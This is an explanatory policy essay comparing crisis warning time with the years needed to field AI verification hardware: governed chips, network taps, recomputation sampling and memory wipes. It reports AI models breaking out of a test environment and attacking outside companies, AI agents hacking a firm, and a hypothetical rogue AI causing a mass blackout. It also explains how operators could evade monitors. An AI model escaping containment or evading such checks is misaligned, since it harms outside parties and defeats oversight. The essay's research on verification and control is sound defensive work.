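# AI crisis warning time and the lead time of hardware governance

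## Warning time, lead time and governed chips

Hardware governance of AI is the use of computer chips to check or limit what people do with advanced AI. A chip can carry features that show where it is, count how much it computes or shut it down when a licence expires, and a government could use those features to confirm that a rival is keeping a promise. Some governments and researchers want such chips to enforce a pause or a treaty on AI. But the chips take years to design, standardise and field, and leaders may have only months to act after the event that makes them want the chips.

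Jeremie and Edouard Harris described such an event in an interview, Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. The brothers are physicists who co-founded the firm Gladstone AI and in 2024 published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. In their scenario, an AI system goes rogue, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. President Trump then meets President Xi in person, because a formal treaty would need Senate ratification, which the brothers consider a non-starter. The two leaders agree to halt frontier training, the computing runs that produce the most capable new models. "You must make sure China stops", Jeremie Harris says, but he adds that the technology to confirm it does not exist today. Xi would want the same assurance about American laboratories, so neither leader could verify that the other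 had kept the agreement.

Without a shock that large, they might never get to the question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in July that binding, enforceable US-China agreements were probably out of reach for now, although the two governments had agreed after a summit in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI.

### Why outside observation is not enough

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2023. To train a model, engineers repeatedly run data through it, measure the error and slightly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One H100 sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 800 years to perform that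 many. Ten thousand of them, splitting the work and constantly exchanging results, would need about a month. Real runs have used more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites public estimates of between 49,000 and 78,000 chips for an early generation of Google's Gemini models.

So many chips in one place are hard to hide. They draw a great deal of power and give off heat, which is one reason Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. But finding the building does not show what its chips are doing. The accelerators that train a new model can also run an existing one for its users (inference), and power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation. A determined state could also disguise training as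 inference. Scher and Thiergart imagine a data centre whose chips are 40% busy during training and 20% busy during inference. Its operators could slow training until the chips were only 20% busy, which would only double the length of the run.

Scher and Thiergart think that giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and that governments could begin inspections immediately if they had the will. But an inspector with enough access to confirm which code is running could also steal it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) therefore calls for verification methods that rivals can trust and that protect their secrets. Governed chips are meant to provide such methods.

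### What a governed chip could do

A governed chip is an AI accelerator with built-in features that let an outside party verify or limit its location or use. Each of these features is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Phones already have milder versions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on an iPhone (CNAS, 2024). Four mechanisms matter most for AI chips.

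Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can sign from somewhere else.

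A chip with a renewable operating licence slows down or stops unless it periodically receives a new digital authorisation from its manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments. In one scheme that Ansari describes, performance drops to 1% of normal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that future chips each contain thousands of small security blocks that check the authorisation independently. An earlier design from the same researchers uses only firmware, the low-level software already on the chip. That would be faster to deploy, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip would have a single point to attack.

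A usage meter counts a chip's operations. If all the chips in a data centre have together recorded too few operations for a large training run, no such run happened there. H100s already contain such counters, but Ansari points out that Nvidia intended them for debugging and that firmware can reach them, so a hostile owner could tamper with them. The threshold for a large run would also need regular revision. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

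Workload attestation is the most ambitious of the four. The chip issues a signed statement about what it has run, such as that a model's training stayed below a set amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data. This depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the chip's owner cannot read or alter. The H100 has one, but a statement about a frontier run has to cover thousands of chips together, and Ansari, writing in April 2026, did not consider the cluster-wide version ready for production.

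*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining all four functions in one device. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. Governments could change the rules by updating the firmware. Updates might be scheduled every three months, and a processor that missed one would block the chip. Once such devices were in place, a new restriction could take effect very quickly, but putting them in place would take years.

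Hardware governance has a long lead time partly because the existing technology is too weak. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that leading chips already have much of the required functionality, but the commercial versions are not meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Ansari rates software-based location checks as a near-term prospect. Secure meters, off-switches and attestation for AI workloads, which a halt on training would rely on most, still need research and development.

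### The timing condition

Whether governed chips arrive in time depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Quantity | Definition | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Warning time | The time from the first clear signal of danger to the moment when restraint must take effect | 24 months |
| D | Decision delay | The part of the warning time that passes before governments take a binding decision | 9 months |
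| L | Lead time | The time from a decision to build governed chips until enough of the world's AI computing power runs on them | 66 months |
| P | Head start | The part of the lead time already completed before the crisis | 0 or 18 months |
| B | Bridging time | The extra time that blunt measures buy before restraint fails | 0 months |

A blunt measure is an emergency step that needs no governed chips, such as stopping shipments, training runs or whole data centres. The chips are in time if

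L − P ≤ W − D + B.

On the left is the work that remains when the crisis begins, and on the right the time available for it.

The values in the table are illustrative. The lead time adds 18 months of development, the low end of a published range, to a published figure of four years for deployment. The warning time of 24 months and the decision delay of 9 months are assumptions, and they leave 15 months to act. With no head start, the work takes 66 months and the chips are 51 months late. If engineers had finished development before the crisis, 48 months of deployment would remain and the chips would be 33 months late.

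Deployment is therefore the larger part of the problem, at 48 months out of 66. A finished design does not help inspectors while the installed base, all the AI chips in service at a given time, consists of ordinary chips. Owners have little reason to retire those early. CNAS (2026) cites analyses in which an H100 rents for more today than it did several years ago. Companies that want more computing power name AI chip manufacturing as their bottleneck, so rapid replacement would strain factories that already cannot keep up. Even if the design were complete and leaders decided on the first day, they would still be 24 months short. Closing the gap without blunt measures would require a head start of 51 months, so the rollout would have to have been under way for almost three years when the first clear signal came.

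The condition assumes no progress during the decision delay, which is correct if the rollout has not begun. A rollout already under way would continue while diplomats talked, and nine more months of deployment would cut the 33-month gap to 24. Lead time also depends heavily on what counts as "enough" in its definition. Petrie and colleagues would start with the frontier laboratories' data centres, which is a far smaller job than replacing the world's stock of chips. They expect that other sites would have to follow soon, because a laboratory could move a secret project elsewhere.

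Governments may also take longer than nine months. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts that the US-China safety process will take at least one to two years, partly because neither country yet has a frontier AI evaluator with clear authority. That forecast is for ordinary diplomacy, and a catastrophe would presumably speed things up. But a two-year delay would use up all the warning time in the example.

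One way to shorten the lead time is to use retrofits, which are monitoring devices added to existing data centres without changing the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats off-chip verification separately from on-chip features, and its off-chip options include network cable taps and analog sensors that help account for computing use. These devices would still have to be designed, tested and installed, but their use would not depend on new accelerators replacing old ones.

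### Where the notice comes from

The warning time starts with a signal, and its length probably depends on the kind of signal. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but shows that worse is possible. The blackout in the Harris brothers' scenario would be an extreme case. Edouard Harris also cites AI agents that have already hacked the company Hugging Face. Visible harm should shorten the decision delay, but it gives little information about how long the world has until something worse happens.

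A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, seen in tests or in use. One possible trigger that Petrie and colleagues give is the discovery that a new model has dangerous superhuman hacking abilities. This discovery could come before anyone is hurt, which would lengthen the warning time. But only a few specialists may know about it at first, and they may disagree about what it means, so governments could waste much of the extra time.

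A political shock is an event that abruptly changes what legislators or leaders will support, whether or not an AI system caused it. A war or a change of government might make a chip mandate possible overnight without any new evidence of danger. Such a shock is better seen as a chance to start work on governed chips early than as the start of the warning time.

People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions from it. Some would build the hardware early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists chip tracking and research on hardware-enabled mechanisms among the preparations for a treaty, and CNAS argued in 2024 that policymakers should start at once, since chips could carry the features without anyone having to use them immediately. Supporters of retrofits would rather equip existing data centres. Others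 doubt that governments should build for an unproven need, or that international AI agreements are wise. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) contend that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey, and R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that Washington keep talking but avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics. Still others would rely on inspectors and blunt measures in an emergency. The camps disagree about five questions: how much notice a crisis would give, how long the hardware takes, how far urgency could shorten the work, what blunt measures could achieve in the meantime, and whether legislators mandate safety hardware in calm times or only after a shock.

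## The case for building the features before a crisis

Advocates of early work accept that few leaders want chips with governance features today. They think a disaster could change that within days, and that leaders would then use whatever tools already existed. Nobody can build verification hardware that quickly, so advocates argue that engineers have to start while demand is low.

Demand was low in September 2026. A week before President Xi's state visit, *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that top American officials doubted anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement on AI. President Trump had just rejected calls to slow AI development, for fear of losing ground to China. After the visit, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) said that the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony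 over action".

Advocates argue that governments hesitate to negotiate agreements they could not verify, and that nobody builds the means of verification because no negotiation requires it. In *We Need AI Treaties*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, the host argues that the technology is urgent because the United States and China must be able to trust each other before they can agree on red lines.

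### A deal without a treaty

The Harris brothers of Gladstone AI expect a disaster to lead to a U.S.-China deal on AI, because they doubt that ordinary diplomacy will. Shortly before their October 2026 interview with Shapira, they published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, a post whose title states the main finding of their interviews with leading negotiators. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reported that in July Jeremie Harris, who has a reputation as a China hawk, was saying that a treaty would have to be considered. By October he expected only a deal between the two countries' leaders after a disaster.

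Other China specialists share the negotiators' pessimism. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a wide gap between the hopes of the AI safety community and those of former officials who have had to extract agreements from Beijing. Its example of a "wide-eyed" scenario is Plan A, in which governments declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

A deal between two leaders would probably leave engineers much less time to prepare the hardware than a treaty, which would take years of negotiation and a Senate vote. If Trump and Xi reached a deal a few weeks after a disaster, they would want proof of compliance almost at once. They would probably also want it continuously, since a later president could drop an unratified promise without anyone's approval. The brothers therefore want Washington to prepare its enforcement tools in advance. Governed chips are one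 candidate, and the interview also covers espionage, laboratory security and deterrence.

The best precedent for such a sudden change is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced no substantive results before the crisis. Nine months later, the two governments had signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct link for emergencies, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

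The terms of that treaty also support the claim that leaders use the tools they have. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because the two sides could not agree on the inspections that an underground ban would require. American scientists had been working on ways to detect nuclear tests since 1959 under Project Vela, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. That work began about three years before the crisis, but the leaders could still agree only on the parts of a ban that each side felt able to check.

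### What the Institute for Progress would build

The brothers recall that when they warned officials about AI in the early 2020s, the officials usually assumed at first that some other agency must be handling it. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a similar gap in verification. It finds that no organisation has a mandate to make sure the technology is deployable if governments need it soon, and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side.

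The report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research, meaning AI development done largely by AI systems. The Institute for Progress proposes a narrow version, under which AI might still improve much faster than it does now. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models.

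Such an agreement is harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors can see whether a data centre is running but not what it is computing. Governments that wanted a reliable deal today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so the Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues' summary of their own report, says that without preparation now, their preferred strategy "will be impossible to implement".

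The report covers four kinds of verification technology, none of them mature, and only one requires governed chips. The others are retrofitted meters, spot checks that rerun a small sample of a rival's computations, and "AI inspectors". An AI inspector would be a trusted AI system that examined a rival's secrets, reported only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then had its memory wiped.

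The Institute for Progress wants an AI Verification Consortium set up to develop these features. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI evaluation body, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when, then fund teams to meet those dates. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but the institute thinks that government backing may be necessary to make rival AI companies cooperate, and that only officials can say which facts an international agreement would depend on.

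Researchers would also need hardware to experiment on. A single state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. The consortium would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment to shared testbeds, where teams could build, tamper with and break verification devices.

Some problems are well defined enough for a simple prize, such as working out what kind of job a cluster is running from its power draw and other outside measurements. For harder problems, the report proposes a contest that imitates a treaty between rivals. Each team, perhaps an AI company or a national AI institute, would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt and run real AI workloads on it. The teams would sign mock agreements about how they could use their chips, and would install verification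 devices on their own clusters or, by consent, on one another's. A team could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. Designers would learn which verification methods fail before a government had to rely on them.

Parts that work separately may not work together at an acceptable cost. The consortium would therefore coordinate a pilot data centre in which outsiders could verify everything, and invite intelligence agencies to try to cheat it. According to the report, this will probably take several attempts. In parallel, DARPA (formerly ARPA) would fund complete prototypes on the model of Project Vela. The National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science, which is too expensive for individual university laboratories and too far from a product for companies.

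Most of this is research, and none of it requires chipmakers to change their products. Ansari likewise advises governments to fund the development of immature mechanisms and to wait until the mechanisms exist before mandating them, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

### The manufacturing window

Ansari's paper adds a deadline that does not depend on when a crisis comes. Hardware rules are enforceable today because so few companies can make advanced chips. If a government can oblige those companies to include a feature, every new chip will carry it, whereas no government could inspect every buyer. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC dominated the most advanced production, with Samsung and Intel its only rivals. The deadline depends on how soon other countries can make their own accelerators, because they could then leave the feature out.

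Ansari sees three trends eroding this leverage. China and others are building their own chip industries. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model requires. And developers are learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections, which would make large training runs harder to find. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

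Ansari places the end of the window at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. The illustrative lead time of 66 months assumes the fastest development in the range Ansari takes from earlier research, and the slowest would bring the total to eight years. A programme that began when the paper appeared in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. In the pessimistic scenario, only the fastest programme would finish in time. In the optimistic one, even the slowest would finish about two years early, but starting a few years late would use up that margin.

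The dates are scenarios, and they are much less certain than the argument. The experts Ansari cites disagree widely about China. One puts its chipmaking "generations behind" in key segments, while another describes domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. American policy could also move the date. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead and buy time. But Ansari reports a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict controls push the rival to develop its own industry faster. If that model is right, such controls could close the window sooner.

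There is another reason to hurry, even if chipmaking stays concentrated. In a separate essay, the Institute for Progress argues that data centres built over the next few years will hold most of the AI hardware of the future. If the features were ready early enough, they could be included in the chips those data centres buy anyway. If they came after the construction boom, governments would have to replace chips that their owners had only just bought. The institute does not expect the market to deliver the features in time, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry could take over.

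### Evidence and forecasts

The best-supported part of the case is that nobody can improvise the hardware in a crisis. According to Ansari, nobody has yet manufactured either of the two main new designs for on-chip metering or tested them against physical attack. Ansari acknowledges that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along. Even so, a working prototype would still be years from widespread use. An emergency might shorten that time by an unknown amount, which could weaken the case for building the features in advance.

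The evidence for sudden political will is thinner. The Cuban Missile Crisis shows that it can happen, but it is one case, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that China has never been through anything like it, which partly explains Beijing's scepticism about arms control. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Frontier models alarmed parts of the Trump administration enough that, as the Los Angeles Times reported, it reversed course over the summer and backed a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. But in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, and two months later the summit still produced little. An incident of that size evidently does not force leaders to act. The Harris brothers forecast that a deadlier one would.

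The argument also assumes that better verification would make a deal possible. The Institute for Progress claims only that parties often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will sign it, not that they would sign once they could. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, gives a reason to doubt that they would. Each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and efforts to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. I think this is a reason not to expect hardware to produce an agreement by itself, but it is also a reason to run contests and pilot projects, which would reveal these trade-offs before negotiators faced them.

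A crisis may also come before the features are ready. With the 66-month lead time, a programme that began in October 2026 and never paused would finish in April 2032. Given 24 months of warning, it would be in time only if the first clear signal came in April 2030 or later. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate their research by 2028. If a deal comes before the technology, the think tank would have intelligence agencies monitor foreign data centres with satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of chip shipments. An unfinished programme would still leave trained people and some tested devices, which might be enough for an agreement that covered only a few sites.

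If no crisis comes, the research will have cost little by the industry's standards, and some of it should still be useful. The Institute for Progress compares AI today to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers could not tell how far a car had been driven. Verification hardware could show customers that they were getting the model they paid for, and help developers protect their weights from theft. Preparation could also help if the public panicked over a danger that turned out to be modest, because it would give politicians a more precise option than a ban on new data centres, which some have already proposed.

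The case is weakest at the step from research to deployment. Even if the research succeeds completely, the chips will be years late, as in the earlier example, if deployment doesn't start until a crisis creates demand. That is true whether the crisis comes in 2029 or 2039. To avoid the delay, governments or large buyers would have to install governed chips in data centres while demand for them was still low, which is a much bigger request than $30 million for a prototype. The alternative is to use verification devices that work with the chips already installed.

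## The case for adding monitoring devices to existing data centres

Replacing the installed base takes 48 of the 66 months in the illustrative timetable for governed chips. Supporters of retrofits want to avoid that step by attaching monitoring devices to the cables and power supplies around today's accelerators. If this works, the mismatch between warning time and lead time is much smaller than it looks.

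Their plan relies on the fact that a chip is useful only if data goes in and results come out. An outsider who had a reliable record of that traffic, and could reproduce the results from the inputs, would not need to see inside the chip or trust its maker. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on this principle, in which the two sides never have to agree on a chip they both trust.

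### From declaration to recomputation

Suppose a company has promised to run an existing AI model for its users and not to train a new one. It first declares which model and code each group of chips runs. Instead of publishing the model, it can deposit a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. Changing a single weight would produce a different hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.

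Inspectors then fit network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing them on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic. The auditor keeps the hashes and the company keeps the data, so the auditor learns no secrets, but the company can no longer change its account of what went in and out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes taps deeper in the data centre that intercept data passing between chips.

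Later, the auditor picks segments of the record at random. For each one, the company must send the original data to a verification facility, which hashes it again to confirm that it is the data that passed through the tap. The facility then runs the declared model on its own trusted computers with the recorded inputs, and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If the company had been training a model across several clusters and disguising the updates passing between them as answers to users, the recomputed answers would not match the recorded ones.

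The facility would handle very sensitive material, including customers' prompts and possibly model weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes cutting it off from all outside networks. The fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents, but these would have to mature first.

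Recomputation can show that the recorded work was reported accurately, but not that the record is complete, because some chips could be running a secret computation whose results never leave the building. The scheme therefore also needs power meters and other sensors, which inspectors use to estimate the site's total computing before subtracting the declared jobs. If they estimate 10^24 operations in a week and the declared jobs account for 8 × 10^23, the company has to explain the remaining fifth. It might reply that its software is inefficient. To judge that claim, inspectors need their own estimate of how efficiently the declared jobs should run on that hardware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such estimates among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

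Another safeguard is to erase a cluster's memory at intervals and prove that nothing survived, so that a secret project cannot build up its results over weeks. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tried this on Nvidia H200 chips. Its paper *Memory Wipes* estimates that a provable wipe would take about 24 hours on the newer GB200, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without permanent storage, it would take about 43 minutes. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3% of a cluster's working time, which an operator might accept. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wipes every few minutes, far more often than a 43-minute wipe would allow, as one of several aggressive measures that could probably gain at least a year if governments adopted them early enough.

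The auditor and the company also both have to trust the taps. The auditor may worry that the company has tampered with them, and the company may worry that they are spying devices. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making each tap simple enough for people to physically inspect its logic. The tap would only collect evidence, and a separate cluster would do the complicated analysis. The company could also fit passive optical splitters to the tap's outgoing cables and monitor everything it sent.

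### How much a small sample can catch

Recomputing everything would take roughly a second data centre for each one under inspection. Sampling makes the scheme affordable. If the auditor checks each segment with probability p, and n segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of segments are checked and 300 are false, the probability of checking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula gives the same result whether there are a thousand segments in total or a million.

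A company would gain very little by falsifying 300 segments in a million. If all segments represent equal amounts of work, it would divert 0.03% of its computing, and a training run that needed the whole cluster for a month would take about 280 years at that rate. To finish sooner, the company would have to falsify many more segments. With 3,000 false ones, its chance of escaping detection falls below one in a trillion if the auditor checks 1% of segments. The auditor could therefore check far fewer. If it checked 0.1%, the company would have a 95% chance of being caught once it had falsified about 3,000 segments, which is still only 0.3% of the million.

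These figures assume that the auditor chooses each segment independently and that the company cannot predict the choice. The hashes help because the company commits to a record before it learns which parts the auditor will check. Suppose the auditor instead saved effort by checking whole blocks of 100 consecutive segments, and the company packed its 300 false segments into three blocks. The auditor would still be checking 1% of the record, but the chance of catching the company would drop from 95% to about 3%.

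The figures also assume that a check always recognises a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the 95% becomes 78%, and if it succeeds one time in ten, 26%. Perfect recognition is hard because chips round their numbers and can add them in a different order depending on the load, so two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different results. Tolerating small differences reduces the risk of accusing honest companies but could let some false segments pass. With no tolerance, if one honest segment in a thousand failed to reproduce, 10,000 checks would produce about ten false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to control this variation. They matter a great deal for a treaty, since a government that had received repeated false alarms might well ignore a real violation.

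### What existing hardware can verify

A treaty that could work with existing chips could not necessarily work immediately. The most detailed assessment of this difference is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025). It sorts possible AI agreements by whether governments could verify them immediately and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

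Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared international project, because members can normally see how such a project uses their contributions. They could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks, if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about what data centres compute, such as a pause on training, are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after the five years. Over the same period, the answer to whether a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies could be verified changes from "no" to "maybe", while the outlook for verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons remains poor.

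The report's scheme for data centres has two parts. Engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware at the sites, and governments would build a mutually verified data centre where sensitive checks could run without exposing secrets. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty will have to cover military and intelligence uses. A narrower agreement might be easier to check. However, the report also assumes "serious effort", which is optimistic for such a small field.

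*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from the same month, looks at the tools one by one. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness in July 2025 |
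|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Log the chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; the taps, the analysis methods and the trusted clusters all need work |
| Analog sensors | Compare total computing with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked code and data all need work |
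| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Ready to implement, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistencies in the official account | Simple and familiar, but accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Look for violations of every kind, including hidden sites | In use already, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

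The three layers governments could use soonest depend on people. Taps and sensors come next, but according to the paper, a determined state could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. If a crisis came soon, an agreement would probably depend on informants, interviews and spies for its first months, with retrofits taking over some of the work as they became available.

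Retrofits are also limited because the strongest versions of the network tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The paper's example is the guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues. Such hardware would effectively be a governed chip, with much of the same lead time.

### Prototypes in 2026

Since those two reports appeared, Ulyssean and Amodo Design have built prototype network taps, in 2025 and 2026 respectively, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which Amodo published after the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s. The recomputation uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs that allows for slight differences between honest runs. At the time of publication, Amodo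 was still building the pilot, while separate teams worked on tap design, power analysis and memory wipes.

A rack is a sensible place to start, but it is a small part of a frontier data centre. The lower public estimate for an early Gemini model was 49,000 chips. Even at 72 chips to a rack, as in Nvidia's GB200 systems, that is about 680 racks. Engineers could reduce the number of taps by drawing the boundary around a whole cluster instead of each rack. But each segment of the record would then describe the work of many more chips, and the verification facility would need more computing power to reproduce it.

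Nobody will know how well the devices resist cheating until skilled people have tried to cheat them. The start-up Lucid Computing is running such a test on racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo Design, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The Institute for Progress wants something similar from its mock-treaty contest, on a larger scale.

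Other researchers are working on a simpler approach, in which inspectors would cap the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, so a cap would make ordinary training extremely slow. Chips that serve users, which is called inference, can send out little more than text. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight occupies one byte, and sending that much through a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference, and Amodo has prototyped a limiter for individual trays of chips.

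To check these interconnect limits, inspectors need only information about the traffic, such as its volume, and not its contents, which removes much of the worry about theft. However, progress in training methods could weaken the limits. Start-ups have trained models across continents by making the chips communicate less, and a treaty violator could use the same techniques inside a single building.

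### The timetable in Plan A

The most ambitious plan for using these devices comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) announces a sequel called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China work together to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

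Under the plan summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would gain control of the hardware by looking for giant data centres and tracing the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's. The plan's verification supplement describes the monitoring technology for these sites, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready. The blog's author had recently recommended grants to organisations building this technology, and so knows the field and has reason to hope that it succeeds.

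In the illustrative crisis, governments have 15 months left to act after a nine-month decision delay. If the technology took one year to develop, three months would remain for installing it. If it took two, the devices would be nine months late before installation began. Both results are far better than the 51-month delay for governed chips, but neither is on time. The five years that Harack and colleagues allow would make verification 45 months late, hardly better than governed chips. They also mention "a few years", and three years would make it 21 months late.

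Finishing development before the crisis would help retrofits much more than governed chips. Governed chips would still be 33 months late, whereas retrofits would have the full 15 months for manufacture and installation. Whether 15 months is enough depends on how many sites the treaty covers and how quickly factories can produce the devices. Plan A also requires moving chips to whitesites, which means dismantling and rebuilding data centres. A first agreement that covered only the largest existing sites and left their chips in place would be much quicker to implement.

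It would also help to start by verifying that data centres run only inference. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* includes building the capacity to convert data centres to inference only, and notes that parts of this are already under way. An inference-only site is easier to check because the model stays fixed. Since all training is banned, inspectors do not have to decide whether an unfamiliar training job is allowed. A government that wants a pause may need no other verification in the first year.

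### Missing parts and permanent limits

Critics reply that the plan depends on equipment nobody has built. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, side-channel protection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. (A side channel is an unintended route for information, such as a pattern in a machine's power draw.) Even *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language defence of the scheme, opens with a warning that many pieces still need extensive work.

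Passive optical taps are one of the less worrying missing parts. They are an established technology, and the remaining questions concern fitting and manufacture. Cankaya expects that some data centres would need new transceivers, the components that convert electrical signals into light, but notes that the industry is already moving to a suitable type of fibre. Analysing the traffic is harder. Researchers have to show that they can use all the traffic from a cluster to tell whether it ran the claimed workload and nothing else, even when an opponent has designed its code to deceive them. More money and staff would speed that up, but nobody can promise a date. One to two years therefore seems plausible for inference-only monitoring that makes cheating slow and risky, but optimistic for a system that could detect almost any violation by a major power.

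Connections between data centres are also difficult to monitor. If a company trains one model at two sites, the traffic between them may be too heavy to record in full, and long cables are hard to secure. One contributor to the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* considers this a rare case, because the next generation of data centres will probably be large enough to train a model on one site. Harack and colleagues assume the opposite, and if they are right, inspectors will have to cover many small sites and the links between them, which would make installation much slower.

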